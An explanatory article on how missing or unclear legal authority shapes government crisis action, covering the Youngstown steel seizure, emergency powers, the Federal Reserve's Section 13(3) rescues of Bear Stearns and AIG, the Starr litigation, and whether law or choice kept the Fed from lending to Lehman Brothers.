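# Missing legal authority in fast-moving government crises, from the 2008 bailouts to AI

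## What legal authority is and how its absence can stop a government

Legal authority is the power that a constitution or statute gives an official or agency to act. Few people think about it in ordinary times, because agencies do much the same things each year under laws that plainly cover them. It matters in a crisis, when officials want to do something new within days and their lawyers cannot find a law that clearly allows it. American officials had this problem in the 2008 financial crisis, as did several governments during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it has since come up over artificial intelligence (AI). Some officials held back, while others stretched an old statute or acted first and looked for the law afterwards.

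Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) in 2008, gave the best-known account of not acting for lack of legal authority. At a 2010 hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, a commissioner asked whether he now wished he had saved Lehman Brothers and sought forgiveness rather than permission. Lehman was the investment bank whose bankruptcy set off the worst of the panic. Bernanke replied that the only way to save it would have been "by breaking the law", and that he was not willing to accept what that would mean for the Federal Reserve and the legal system. Earlier in the hearing he had said that he expected the failure to be catastrophic. By his account, he wanted to prevent it and stopped because the law didn't allow him to. Does a lack of authority really stop officials, or do they cite it only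 when they don't want to act?

### Why an agency needs a statute

Unlike a private company, which may do anything the law does not forbid, a government may do only what the law permits, as Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018) point out in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*. The three were the chief lawyers of the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Treasury during the 2008 crisis. An agency owes its existence to a statute and has no other source of authority. A president, however, gets some powers directly from the Constitution, which is why the leading American case on missing authority, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), concerns a president.

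The steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Two statutes let a president take property under set conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President give government orders priority and direct supplies for national defense. The government called the DPA's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, and relied instead on the President's constitutional powers taken as a whole.

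The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the majority opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

Lawyers today rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General. Jackson graded presidential power by its relation to the will of Congress:

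- When a president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, the power is at its greatest, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight". Silence from Congress may in practice invite action there, and Jackson thought the outcome likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- When a president acts against the express or implied will of Congress, the power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

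Jackson put the steel seizure in his "lowest ebb" category because Congress had already provided other procedures for getting supplies and settling strikes. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labor disputes. Untried measures tend to fall in the "twilight zone" instead, which is one reason crisis lawyers can disagree in good faith about the same plan.

### Four kinds of gap

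Legal authority can fall short in four ways that call for different solutions, although the steel case might suggest that a power either exists or does not.

Sometimes no official has the legal power to act. Alvarez and colleagues write that in 2008 no federal official could take over and wind down a failing financial firm that was not a bank. No agency could put capital into a bank that was short of it either, though some foreign governments could, including Britain's and Switzerland's. Only a new statute can close such a gap, and in October 2008 Congress passed one that allowed the capital injections.

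A power may also exist while its limits are unclear. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, lets the President "regulate" imports and other dealings with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency. In 2025 President Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, which no president had done before. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the six justices split evenly on the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine, the Court's rule that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions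 of vast economic or political significance. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the words was enough. Both approaches make it harder for an official to claim a large new power from an old, general verb. But the tariffs had stayed in force throughout the litigation, because the lower courts that ruled against them put their own rulings on hold.

An agency can have the power to act in a crisis but lack the money. Congress created a standing fund for public-health emergencies in 1983 with $30 million and refilled it only twice, in 1987 and 1993. KFF Health News' *A FEMA-Like Fund Exists To Fight Zika* (2016) reports that the fund held $57,000 in June 2016, when the Zika virus was spreading. Officials could not spend first and settle up later, because the Antideficiency Act bars federal employees from spending or promising money before Congress has appropriated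 it, or more than Congress has appropriated, according to *Antideficiency Act*, a summary by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The law also bars them from accepting volunteer work, except in emergencies involving human life or property. An agency that breaks the law must report itself to the President and Congress.

The act carries criminal penalties, but no one had ever been prosecuted under it by August 2016, according to American Action Forum's *The Antideficiency Act* (2016). Agencies had suspended or removed eight employees over the previous ten years. Officials probably comply more because violations are reported to Congress and threaten their careers than because they fear prison. Congress later addressed the shortage itself through a rapid-response fund at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GAO found that the fund received $800 million between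 2019 and 2023, but $600 million of that came in 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

The last gap occurs when an agency has a legal power but no practical means of using it. Bernanke told the inquiry commission that before 2008 the Federal Reserve could write rules for risky mortgages but could not enforce them on many of the lenders. It would have had to depend on state and other regulators, and it was slow to see what those lenders were doing because it did not supervise them. The example fits only partly, since the Federal Reserve also lacked the legal power to enforce its rules. But it does show that a rule is of little use to an agency that has no staff on site and cannot see what is happening.

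Officials have the most room for choice when it is unclear how far their legal authority reaches. If a statute is vague, an official can often find lawyers to argue either that it permits an action or that it doesn't. An official with no statute, no money or no inspectors has little basis for arguing that they can act.

### What declaring an emergency does

In some countries, declaring an emergency comes close to removing these problems, but the US Constitution has no general emergency clause, only a provision for suspending habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention) during rebellion or invasion. In the steel case, Jackson rejected the old argument that necessity itself gives the executive power to act. He suspected that the framers had left such a power out on purpose because they feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

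Congress has instead enacted standby powers, which are written before an emergency and set conditions for their use. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) reports that by 1973 a Senate committee could list some 470 provisions of law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency, most of them dormant until a president declared one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set common rules for these declarations, requiring the President to send each one to Congress immediately and publish it. Even after a declaration, officials may use standby powers only once the President specifies the provisions of law they will act under, as a Department of Justice legal opinion (2016) notes.

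Ending an emergency is harder than starting one. Under the National Emergencies Act, as reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' manual, an emergency lapses after a year unless the President gives notice that it continues, and presidents can renew it indefinitely. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

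A declaration of national emergency therefore gives a president only the powers on a fixed list. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 provisions on it; Michigan Public (2025) put the list kept by her organization, the Brennan Center for Justice, at 150. Some are very broad, including powers to shut down communications facilities and to freeze assets. In 2025 President Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law with a 30-day limit, and said that he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not extend it. Goitein notes that none of the 137 provisions gives a president any authority over that police force. Declaring an emergency also does not expand the powers that are on the list. The 2025 tariffs were struck down even though they rested on declared emergencies.

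### From legal opinion to lawsuit

A declaration only makes available powers that Congress has already written into law, so government lawyers usually start by looking for a statute that fits the crisis. If none fits well, they may turn to an improvised legal theory, which reads an existing law to allow a use its drafters did not have in mind. A general counsel or the Attorney General then signs an opinion, which does not bind a court but gives the officials who must carry out the order a reason to do so. After they act, people harmed by the action sue if they can, and the legislature eventually ratifies the action, rewrites the power or takes it away.

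Governments sometimes act first and get legal authority afterward. In the spring of 1861, with the South in secession and Congress out of session, President Abraham Lincoln blockaded southern ports and enlarged the army and navy on his own decision. In July he told Congress that he had taken these measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them, and Congress approved the enlargement of the forces. Congress can also take authority away after a crisis. It added powers during the 2008 crisis but removed others two years later, including the Federal Reserve's power to lend to a single failing firm.

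Courts act late in this sequence, so an emergency measure can easily achieve its purpose or cause harm before a judge rules on it. The Supreme Court decided the steel case just under eight weeks after the seizure, which is very fast for that court. The first of the 2025 tariffs lasted about a year.

In many cases no judge ever rules on whether the government had legal authority, because a US federal court will hear a challenge only from someone with standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the government's act caused and that a ruling could remedy. The steel companies had lost control of their mills, and importers had paid the tariffs, so both easily met this test. A rescue loan to a bank seldom hurts anyone so directly. The bank will not complain, and the Supreme Court has held since 1923 that a federal taxpayer's tiny share in the cost of a program is generally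 not enough for standing. Courts may therefore never review such an act, however weak its legal basis, which leaves the opinion of the government's own lawyers as the final judgment on whether it was legal. Later lawyers can then cite that opinion as a precedent. Justice William Douglas remarked in *Youngstown* that what a president does in extremity may never reach a definitive constitutional ruling.

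Refusals to act get even less scrutiny. An official who declines to step in, citing a lack of legal authority, rarely has to defend that reading of the law in court, so it usually goes untested.

### When a gap binds

A lack of legal authority constrains officials when they would have acted differently with clear authority, for example by acting sooner or on a larger scale. During the Zika outbreak, health officials found money in another program, according to GAO, but finding it took time, and the lack of authority constrained them to that extent. It does not constrain officials who go ahead anyway, as Truman did until the courts stopped him. It also does not constrain those who would have stayed out regardless because they thought the measure unwise or unpopular, and who cite the law only as a public justification.

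This test concerns something that did not happen, so the evidence is nearly always indirect. The most persuasive evidence comes from officials who wanted to do two similar things at once and had authority for only one. Jackson's opinion in the steel case gives an example in a footnote. In 1940 President Roosevelt proposed to transfer both old destroyers and new small patrol boats to Britain. Jackson, then Attorney General, advised that Congress had authorized the transfer of the destroyers, if the navy certified that it could spare them, but had prohibited the transfer of the boats. Roosevelt exchanged the destroyers for air and naval bases and did not transfer the boats. This is strong evidence that the law stopped him from transferring the boats, though they were probably less important than the destroyers, which made the law easier to obey.

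The next kind of evidence is documents from the time. A lawyer's written refusal is strong evidence that missing authority stopped officials if they dropped a worked-out plan on receiving it. So is a request to Congress for the power, if they made it before anyone needed an excuse. What officials do once they get the power is also informative. If they use it within days to do what they had said they could not, the lack of authority probably did stop them. If they leave it unused, something else was holding them back.

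Testimony after the event is weaker evidence than documents from the time, because it is more comfortable to say "we were not allowed to" than "we decided not to". Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, told Bernanke that he had seen no documents from the time discussing legal bars to a Lehman rescue. The commission's final report attributed the refusal to financial, political, practical and philosophical reasons. The missing documents don't prove that the law was a pretext, though, because officials may write little about a limit they all take for granted.

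## Bear Stearns and AIG: fitting rescues to the Federal Reserve's lending power

Six months before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve helped rescue a smaller investment bank, Bear Stearns. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, it agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG). The Federal Reserve relied on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act for both rescues, which allows emergency loans to borrowers other than banks. According to Alvarez and colleagues, until October 2008 this was the only tool any federal agency had for a failing financial firm that was not a bank. But Section 13(3) authorized only lending, and both rescues went further. The Federal Reserve took on most of the risk of some $30 billion of Bear's assets, and the government acquired almost four-fifths of AIG.

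### What Section 13(3) allowed in 2008

Congress enacted the clause in 1932, during the Depression, to help businesses that could not get bank credit. By 1936 the reserve banks, the twelve regional banks that do the Federal Reserve's lending, had made 123 loans under it, totaling about $1.5 million. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2015), the trial court's ruling in a later lawsuit over AIG, lists some of the borrowers. A typewriter company borrowed $300,000, and another firm borrowed $25,000 to pay farmers for grapes, pledging barrels of brandy and rum as collateral. The Federal Reserve made no more loans under the clause until 2008.

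The clause applied only in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Federal Reserve's lawyers read this as a test of the whole economy rather than of each borrower's troubles, and in March 2008 nobody at the Fed disputed that the economy met it.

The loan normally needed the votes of at least five members of the Board of Governors, the seven-seat body that oversees the system. When Bear needed money, two seats were vacant and one of the five governors was traveling and could not be reached. The other four approved the loan under a provision that Congress had added after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It let the available members act by unanimous vote if there were fewer than five of them and the matter could not wait.

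The reserve bank also had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks, because Congress did not want the Federal Reserve to displace private lenders. This evidence was easy to obtain for a firm that every private lender had just turned down.

The hardest condition concerned repayment. A loan had to be "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction of the Federal reserve bank", meaning it needed either a guarantor or collateral. The clause did not specify how much collateral was enough. Alvarez and colleagues note that an earlier proposal to give the same power to a different agency required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured, and that Section 13(3) lacks those words. One could infer from this omission that Congress meant to let a reserve bank risk some loss. The three lawyers instead inferred a stricter rule from the clause's purpose. They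 reasoned that Congress had authorized loans, not gifts, so a reserve bank must reasonably expect full repayment. That reading is sensible, but the text doesn't require it. The Federal Reserve later gave inadequate security as its reason for not lending to Lehman.

Until 1991, the clause also limited which notes a reserve bank could "discount", meaning advance cash against a written promise to pay. The notes had to finance farming, industry or commerce, so a firm that dealt in stocks and bonds did not qualify. After the stock market crash of 1987, Congress repealed the restriction so that a securities firm could borrow on its own promissory note, backed by any collateral that satisfied the reserve bank. Senator Christopher Dodd said at the time that the change would give the Federal Reserve flexibility if the financial system threatened to collapse. When the Federal Reserve lent to an investment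 bank in 2008, it was therefore using a power that Congress had provided 17 years earlier. The legal difficulty came from what it did in addition to lending.

### Bear Stearns: from a pass-through loan to Maiden Lane

On Friday, March 14, 2008, Bear needed cash to get through the day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan Chase's bank, which passed the money on to Bear. Alvarez and colleagues write that officials first thought of this as an ordinary loan to a bank, which requires neither an emergency nor a special vote. But Bear owned all the collateral, and JPMorgan would owe nothing if Bear failed to repay. Because repayment depended on Bear, the Board decided that the loan was really to Bear and invoked Section 13(3). Its lawyers could have avoided the problem of the missing governor by relying on the transaction's form and treating it as a loan to JPMorgan's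 bank.

Bear repaid the money the following Monday. By then JPMorgan had agreed to buy the firm, but it did not want to take on about $30 billion of Bear's assets, mostly tied to mortgages. The simplest answer would have been for the government to buy them, but no federal agency then had the power to buy troubled assets from a private firm. The New York Fed reached much the same result in four steps:

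1. It set up a new company, Maiden Lane LLC, and became its managing member.
2. It lent Maiden Lane about $28.8 billion under Section 13(3). JPMorgan lent the company another $1 billion and agreed to be repaid last.
3. Maiden Lane used the money to buy the assets from Bear and pledged them to the New York Fed as security.
4. As Maiden Lane collected on the assets or sold them, it repaid the New York Fed first and JPMorgan second. The New York Fed also had a right to share in anything left over.

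On paper, the Federal Reserve had made a secured loan to a corporation, which Section 13(3) allowed, but in economic terms it was close to being the corporation's owner. It supplied about 97 percent of the money, managed the corporation, and would bear any losses beyond the first $1 billion and share in any gain. The condition that a borrower must have no other source of credit also means little when the lender has created the borrower. The legal theory was improvised. The drafters of 1932 had in mind businesses like the typewriter company, not a company formed to hold assets that the lender could not buy itself.

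Alvarez and colleagues defend the design on practical grounds. It let the New York Fed manage the collateral itself, without arguing with JPMorgan about its value or when to sell it, and publish that value regularly. They treat setting up the company as an incidental part of making the loan. None of this quite answers the objection that the loan amounted to a purchase. Their better argument is that the Federal Reserve expected to get its money back, because a central bank can wait for prices to recover when private owners have to sell. The Federal Reserve was repaid with interest, and it earned several billion dollars more from Maiden Lane and two similar companies that it set up for AIG later in 2008. The repayment suggests the collateral was adequate, but it doesn't settle whether Section 13(3) allowed the arrangement. No court decided that question, because AIG's was the only one of these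 rescues that anyone challenged.

### AIG and the 79.9 percent stake

AIG had sold what amounted to insurance on mortgage-related debt, and as that debt lost value, its customers demanded cash. On Friday, September 12, 2008, the company told the New York Fed that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By Monday it needed at least $75 billion. Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, asked JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to arrange a private loan. Wheeler found that they failed mainly because bankers believed AIG needed tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth. The Federal Reserve judged AIG's collateral sufficient because the company could pledge its shares in large, healthy insurance businesses. The private lenders' doubts show how much the words "to the satisfaction of the Federal reserve bank" left to the Reserve Bank's judgment.

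On September 16 the Board voted unanimously to lend AIG up to $85 billion at about 12 percent interest, plus fees. In return the government would receive 79.9 percent of AIG's equity, and AIG would have to replace its chief executive. Officials kept the stake below 80 percent because a larger one would probably have forced the New York Fed to put AIG's assets and debts on its own books. AIG's twelve directors had about two hours to decide, and all but one voted for the loan because the alternative was bankruptcy.

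The Federal Reserve had never before demanded equity from a Section 13(3) borrower. The Board had approved warrants, which are options to buy shares at a set price and carry no votes until the holder uses them. The agreement AIG signed on September 22 instead provided for preferred stock with 79.9 percent of the votes. This change meant that the government did not have to pay about $30 billion to use the warrants, and it avoided a vote by AIG's shareholders. The stock's stated price was $500,000 plus the commitment to lend. Wheeler found that the Board never voted on the new terms.

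Government lawyers doubted that any part of the government could hold the stock. Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, told Thomas Baxter, his counterpart at the New York Fed, that owning it would not work for the Federal Reserve, "trust or no trust". Baxter wrote in October that "there is no power" for the Federal Reserve to hold AIG shares. The Treasury lacked the power too. Officials settled on a trust that held the stock for the Treasury's sole benefit. Its three trustees had long ties to the Federal Reserve System. The day after the Board's vote, a lawyer at Davis Polk, the New York Fed's outside law firm, suggested that taking the equity might be an implied part of setting a loan's conditions. But the lawyer added that the government was "on thin ice and they know it", and asked who was going to challenge it.

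Outsiders rarely see such exchanges. The agencies' exchanges became public because the government defended taking the equity as lawful, so the judge ordered it in November 2013 to hand over its legal advice on that question. Davis Polk's papers became public during the 2014 trial, after the government called two of the firm's lawyers to testify about their advice and the judge ordered the firm to produce its communications on the rescue. The trial also revealed that the New York Fed had a "Doomsday Book" with guidance on what the government could do in a crisis.

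Alvarez and colleagues, two of whom worked on the AIG loan, argue that the power to lend includes the power to take shares in the borrower, because any lender may charge for risk. Section 13(3) made loans subject to whatever "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" the Board prescribed, and another section gave the reserve banks the incidental powers needed for banking. Commercial lenders often ask a troubled borrower for a share of future profits, known as an equity kicker. If the Federal Reserve could charge only interest, they say, taxpayers would carry the risk of a rescue while the shareholders who had let the firm get into trouble took most of the gain.

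A law passed in October 2008 gives their reading some support. The ruling on appeal, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost and Wallach, 2017), points out that the law required the Federal Reserve to tell Congress about any warrants or other potential equity it received for a Section 13(3) loan. This requirement did not itself authorize the Federal Reserve to take equity, but Congress would have been unlikely to require reports on a practice it considered illegal.

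Wheeler took the opposite view. He reasoned that interest is the only charge the Federal Reserve Act mentions for an emergency loan, and that an agency can use incidental powers only to carry out powers it already has. Nor were the shares collateral, because a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, and the government kept the shares and sold them for its own profit. Wheeler also pointed to a 1945 law that bars agencies from taking control of a corporation to make it an arm of the government unless Congress expressly agrees.

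The comparison with commercial lending fits the warrants better than the voting stake that replaced them. The rules that Alvarez and colleagues cite let national banks accept warrants and other claims on a borrower's profits. They do not show that a lender may take most of the votes and choose the chief executive, and a lender can be paid for its risk without doing either. The case for taking control is therefore much weaker than the case for taking some equity, which is respectable.

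Congress solved part of the problem in October 2008 with a law that let the Treasury buy shares in financial firms. The Treasury then used the law to put capital into AIG, without having to justify the purchase as a loan.

### Starr v. United States

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the insurer's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. About 275,000 shareholders joined the case. After a 37-day trial, Judge Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that the government had committed an illegal exaction, meaning it had obtained property it had no authority to demand. The government had argued that AIG's directors agreed to the terms, but Wheeler held that a private party's consent cannot make an unauthorized government act lawful.

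The shareholders won no money, however. Damages depended on how much worse off they were than if the government had done nothing, in which case AIG would have gone bankrupt within days and their shares would have been worthless. As an adviser to AIG's board had put it in 2008, 20 percent of something was better than 100 percent of nothing. The government made $22.7 billion from selling its shares, by Wheeler's figure, or at least $17.6 billion by the appeals court's. The result troubled Wheeler because, if the government can never owe damages to a firm it has saved from bankruptcy, it can often ignore the limits in Section 13(3) and impose almost any terms.

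Both sides appealed, and in May 2017 the appeals court threw out the ruling without deciding whether the government had acted lawfully. It held that the shareholders lacked standing. The court assumed that they had suffered a concrete injury, but a plaintiff must also assert its own rights. Prost and Wallach treat issuing new shares on bad terms as an injury to the company, which shareholders suffer only through owning it. The claim therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue. In a separate opinion agreeing with the outcome, Judge Evan Wallach wrote that he thought Section 13(3) did not prohibit the government from taking equity. The other two judges did not decide that question. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on March 26, 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

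Almost ten years after the loan, no binding decision had settled whether a power to lend includes a power to take shares. The shareholders' challenge failed, as Alvarez and colleagues say, but the appeals court did not endorse their reading of the statute. The Davis Polk lawyer's question was shrewd because, although shareholders did challenge the government, the appeals court ruled that only AIG could press the claim, and AIG owed its survival to the loan.

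### What Congress changed in 2010

Congress rewrote Section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve may now make emergency loans to nonbanks only through facilities with broad eligibility, designed to support the financial system as a whole. It may not lend to insolvent borrowers, and it may not set up a program to save a single firm from failure or take assets off that firm's books. The Treasury Secretary must approve each facility, and the collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.

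These rules would have prohibited the loan to AIG and both of the Bear Stearns loans. They still allowed another kind of lending that the Federal Reserve had begun in 2008, which let hundreds of borrowers in a troubled market, such as the one for short-term company debt, borrow on the same terms. To replace single-firm rescues, the act gave the government a procedure for winding down a large financial firm outside ordinary bankruptcy.

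Congress also limited the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. In October 2008 the FDIC used an exception in its statute, meant for threats to the whole financial system, to guarantee new debt issued by banks across the country. Under Dodd-Frank, Congress must approve any such guarantee program. Alvarez and colleagues object that officials will lack tools at the start of the next crisis, when acting is cheapest. The argument for the limits is that they leave the largest commitments of public money to elected politicians and give firms less reason to count on a rescue.

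The Federal Reserve's lending power was still large after Dodd-Frank ended its use to rescue single firms. In the spring of 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the economy, the Federal Reserve used it with the Treasury's approval to support money market funds, large and midsize companies, and state and local governments. Several of these programs reused the Maiden Lane design of lending through a purpose-built company, which Dodd-Frank still allowed. The company bought bonds or loans with money borrowed from a reserve bank, and the Treasury put in money to absorb the first losses. Congress had not voted money for the Maiden Lane companies, but in March 2020 it provided up to $454 billion for this kind of support.

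In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve used Section 13(3) to offer banks loans of up to a year against government bonds and similar securities. It valued this collateral at face value, although rising interest rates had pushed many of the securities' market prices well below that. A bank could therefore borrow more than its collateral would have sold for, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that collateral must protect taxpayers. The Federal Reserve had two other protections. A borrowing bank remained liable for the whole debt, and the Treasury pledged $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to steady the dollar's exchange rate.

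That same weekend, regulators protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the insured limit of $250,000. They used the FDIC's exception for threats to the financial system, which was available because both banks had failed and the FDIC had taken them over. To guarantee all deposits at banks that were still open, the FDIC would have needed approval from Congress.

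## Lehman Brothers: whether missing authority was the reason or an excuse

The Federal Reserve lent to Bear Stearns in March 2008 and to AIG on September 16. Lehman Brothers got no such loan, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Since October 2008, officials have said that the law left them no way to save it. The economist Laurence Ball (2016) disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*. He argues, as a matter of history, that a lack of legal authority was not what held officials back. He also argues, as a matter of law and finance, that the Federal Reserve did have the authority, because Lehman could have given adequate security for a loan.

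Whether the law allowed a loan to Lehman is a separate question from why officials refused to make one. They might have sincerely misread a law that allowed the loan, or they might have refused for political reasons to make a loan that was also illegal.

### The last weekend

Lehman relied heavily on repos, which are very short-term loans in which the borrower hands over securities and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. It normally renewed these loans, but in the second week of September its lenders began to refuse, and by Friday the 12th Lehman had less than $2 billion in cash.

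Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner of the New York Fed spent the weekend trying to sell Lehman to the British bank Barclays. By Saturday they had a tentative deal. Barclays would buy everything except $40 billion of hard-to-sell assets, which a group of Wall Street firms would finance. But the New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's debts immediately, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. British law required a shareholder vote first, which would have taken a month or two, and the British regulator would not waive the requirement. The deal had collapsed by late Sunday morning. That afternoon Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told Lehman's executives to file for bankruptcy by midnight.

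The Federal Reserve did lend to Lehman's New York brokerage. Overnight loans of up to $28 billion kept the brokerage open for three more days, until Barclays bought most of it. The money came from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, a program that the Federal Reserve had set up in March under Section 13(3) to lend to investment banks. Lehman had already borrowed $1.6 billion from the program on March 18, according to a chronology by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010).

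### The officials' case

Ben Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner all say that a loan to the whole firm would have been illegal because Lehman did not have enough collateral. Their argument is strongest if Lehman owed more than it owned, because a loan would not have fixed that. Bank of America's chief executive, who had considered buying the firm, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Lehman had overvalued its real estate and other assets. If so, Lehman would have used the Federal Reserve's cash to repay creditors who were pulling out and then failed anyway, leaving the Federal Reserve with the worst assets. In his memoir, Bernanke recalls Geithner warning him on Sunday that they would be "lending into an unstoppable run".

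Fresh capital might have stopped the run, but no agency had the power to provide it until Congress acted in October. A guarantee of all Lehman's obligations might also have worked, but Ball and the officials agree that the Federal Reserve could not legally give an unlimited guarantee without security. JPMorgan guaranteed Bear's debts, and AIG had valuable insurance companies to pledge. On this account, the Federal Reserve applied the same rule to all three firms, and only Lehman failed to meet it.

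The argument is coherent, and it makes the legal limit hard to separate from the practical one. If a loan is bound to fail, the lender cannot reasonably expect repayment, which also makes the loan illegal.

### What the record shows about collateral

If officials had refused Lehman a loan for lack of collateral, someone should have compared the collateral with the loan. Ball searched the emails, memos and testimony collected by the inquiry commission and the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, and found no such comparison.

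Ball did find plans to lend to Lehman. In May 2008, New York Fed analysts simulated a run on Lehman like the one on Bear Stearns. In the simulation, Lehman lost $88 billion of repo funding and ended up $67 billion short of cash, but the analysts had assumed no help from the Federal Reserve. Ball points out that a repo lender who withdraws must return the securities held as collateral, so Lehman would have had more than enough to pledge for a $67 billion loan. On September 10, Geithner asked his staff to work out three options, including one in which the Federal Reserve would replace Lehman's repo lenders. A planning memo from that week suggested support lasting from two months to a year. Its list of open legal questions did not include whether Lehman had enough collateral or whether a loan would be lawful. On Saturday evening, about 30 hours before the bankruptcy filing, a lawyer at the Board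 wrote to Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, that the New York Fed's legal staff thought a plan for Lehman's repos was workable.

In 2010 the inquiry commission asked Bernanke for the collateral analysis, the names of the people who had done it, and the size of the shortfall in dollars. He gave no figure, and replied that New York Fed officials had told him about the problem by phone. Alvarez said that nobody had written a valuation because there was no time, but that people "had a pretty good feeling" for what Lehman was worth. The lack of time is only a partial excuse. Baxter testified for the New York Fed in 2010 that it had sent two monitors into each of the big investment banks after setting up its lending programs in March 2008, partly to make sure that the banks would repay any loans.

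Baxter wrote to the commission that the Federal Reserve had never seriously considered a loan to tide Lehman over, because it would have been "a bridge to nowhere". This is hard to reconcile with Bernanke's account, in which officials rejected the loan because of a collateral shortage.

Later press reports also support Ball. Stewart and Eavis (2014), in *Revisiting the Lehman Brothers Bailout That Never Was*, reported that a group inside the New York Fed was leaning toward the view that Lehman was narrowly solvent, but that its analysis never reached senior officials. PBS's *Six Years After Lehman* quotes an unnamed Federal Reserve official who told the same reporters that the lawyers were always at hand and "never said we couldn't do it". Anonymous recollections after six years are weak evidence, but these match the documents.

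The missing paperwork is weaker evidence for Ball than the plans that survive. Alvarez's office wrote a legal memo for each Section 13(3) loan that the Board approved, so we would not expect one for a loan that nobody put to a vote. Officials also did much of that weekend's business by phone or in person. The surviving plans show staff working on a loan for days without anyone objecting that it was illegal.

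### Was there enough collateral?

Ball's simplest calculation uses Lehman's last accounts, for August 31, which showed assets of $600 billion and debts of $572 billion. Other financial firms thought Lehman had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion. Subtracting $30 billion leaves assets of $570 billion. Ball then supposes that everyone who could demand cash did so at once. Lehman's long-term lenders could not demand the $115 billion it owed them, because it was not due for at least a year.

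- The most cash Lehman could have needed was $572 billion − $115 billion = $457 billion.
- The assets left over as a cushion were $570 billion − $457 billion = $113 billion.

The Federal Reserve would therefore have held about $125 of assets for every $100 it lent. The long-term lenders provide that margin, because they would have lost money before the Federal Reserve did. This is why Ball treats collateral and solvency as different questions. A firm can owe somewhat more than it owns and still have enough collateral for a loan, and in 2008 Section 13(3) did not require a borrower to be solvent.

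Ball also estimates what Lehman would have needed to stay open for four weeks. Departing repo lenders would have taken $66 billion, derivatives customers might have demanded $9 billion in collateral, and other drains would have come to $14 billion. Lehman had about $1 billion on hand, so it would have had to borrow $88 billion. It owned at least $131 billion of stocks, corporate debt, mortgages and other assets of types that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility accepted after the Federal Reserve widened its rules on September 14. In the 2018 book version of *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball lowered his estimates of both the borrowing need and the collateral. For both versions, the table applies the Federal Reserve's discount for the New York brokerage, which could borrow only 83.3 percent of the value of most of its collateral.

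| $ billion | 2016 estimate | 2018 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash Lehman needed | 88 | 84 |
| Eligible collateral (at least) | 131 | 114 |
| Loan the collateral would support | 109 | 95 |
| Margin | 21 | 11 |

The revision roughly halves the margin but leaves it positive. On the 2018 figures, the collateral could have lost about a quarter of its stated value and still covered the loan.

I trust the estimate of Lehman's needs less than the estimate of its collateral. Ball assumes that lenders against Treasury securities would have stayed, as most of them did with the New York brokerage, and that JPMorgan would have kept processing Lehman's repos despite its threat to stop. Bernanke told the commission that Lehman depended on credit in the hundreds of billions. Ball's worst case covers a run that large, but the loan would have been more than five times the size of AIG's and partly secured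 by commercial property and stakes in private companies. Section 13(3) may have allowed such a loan, but it is hard to imagine a central bank agreeing to it on a Sunday afternoon.

### How insolvent was Lehman?

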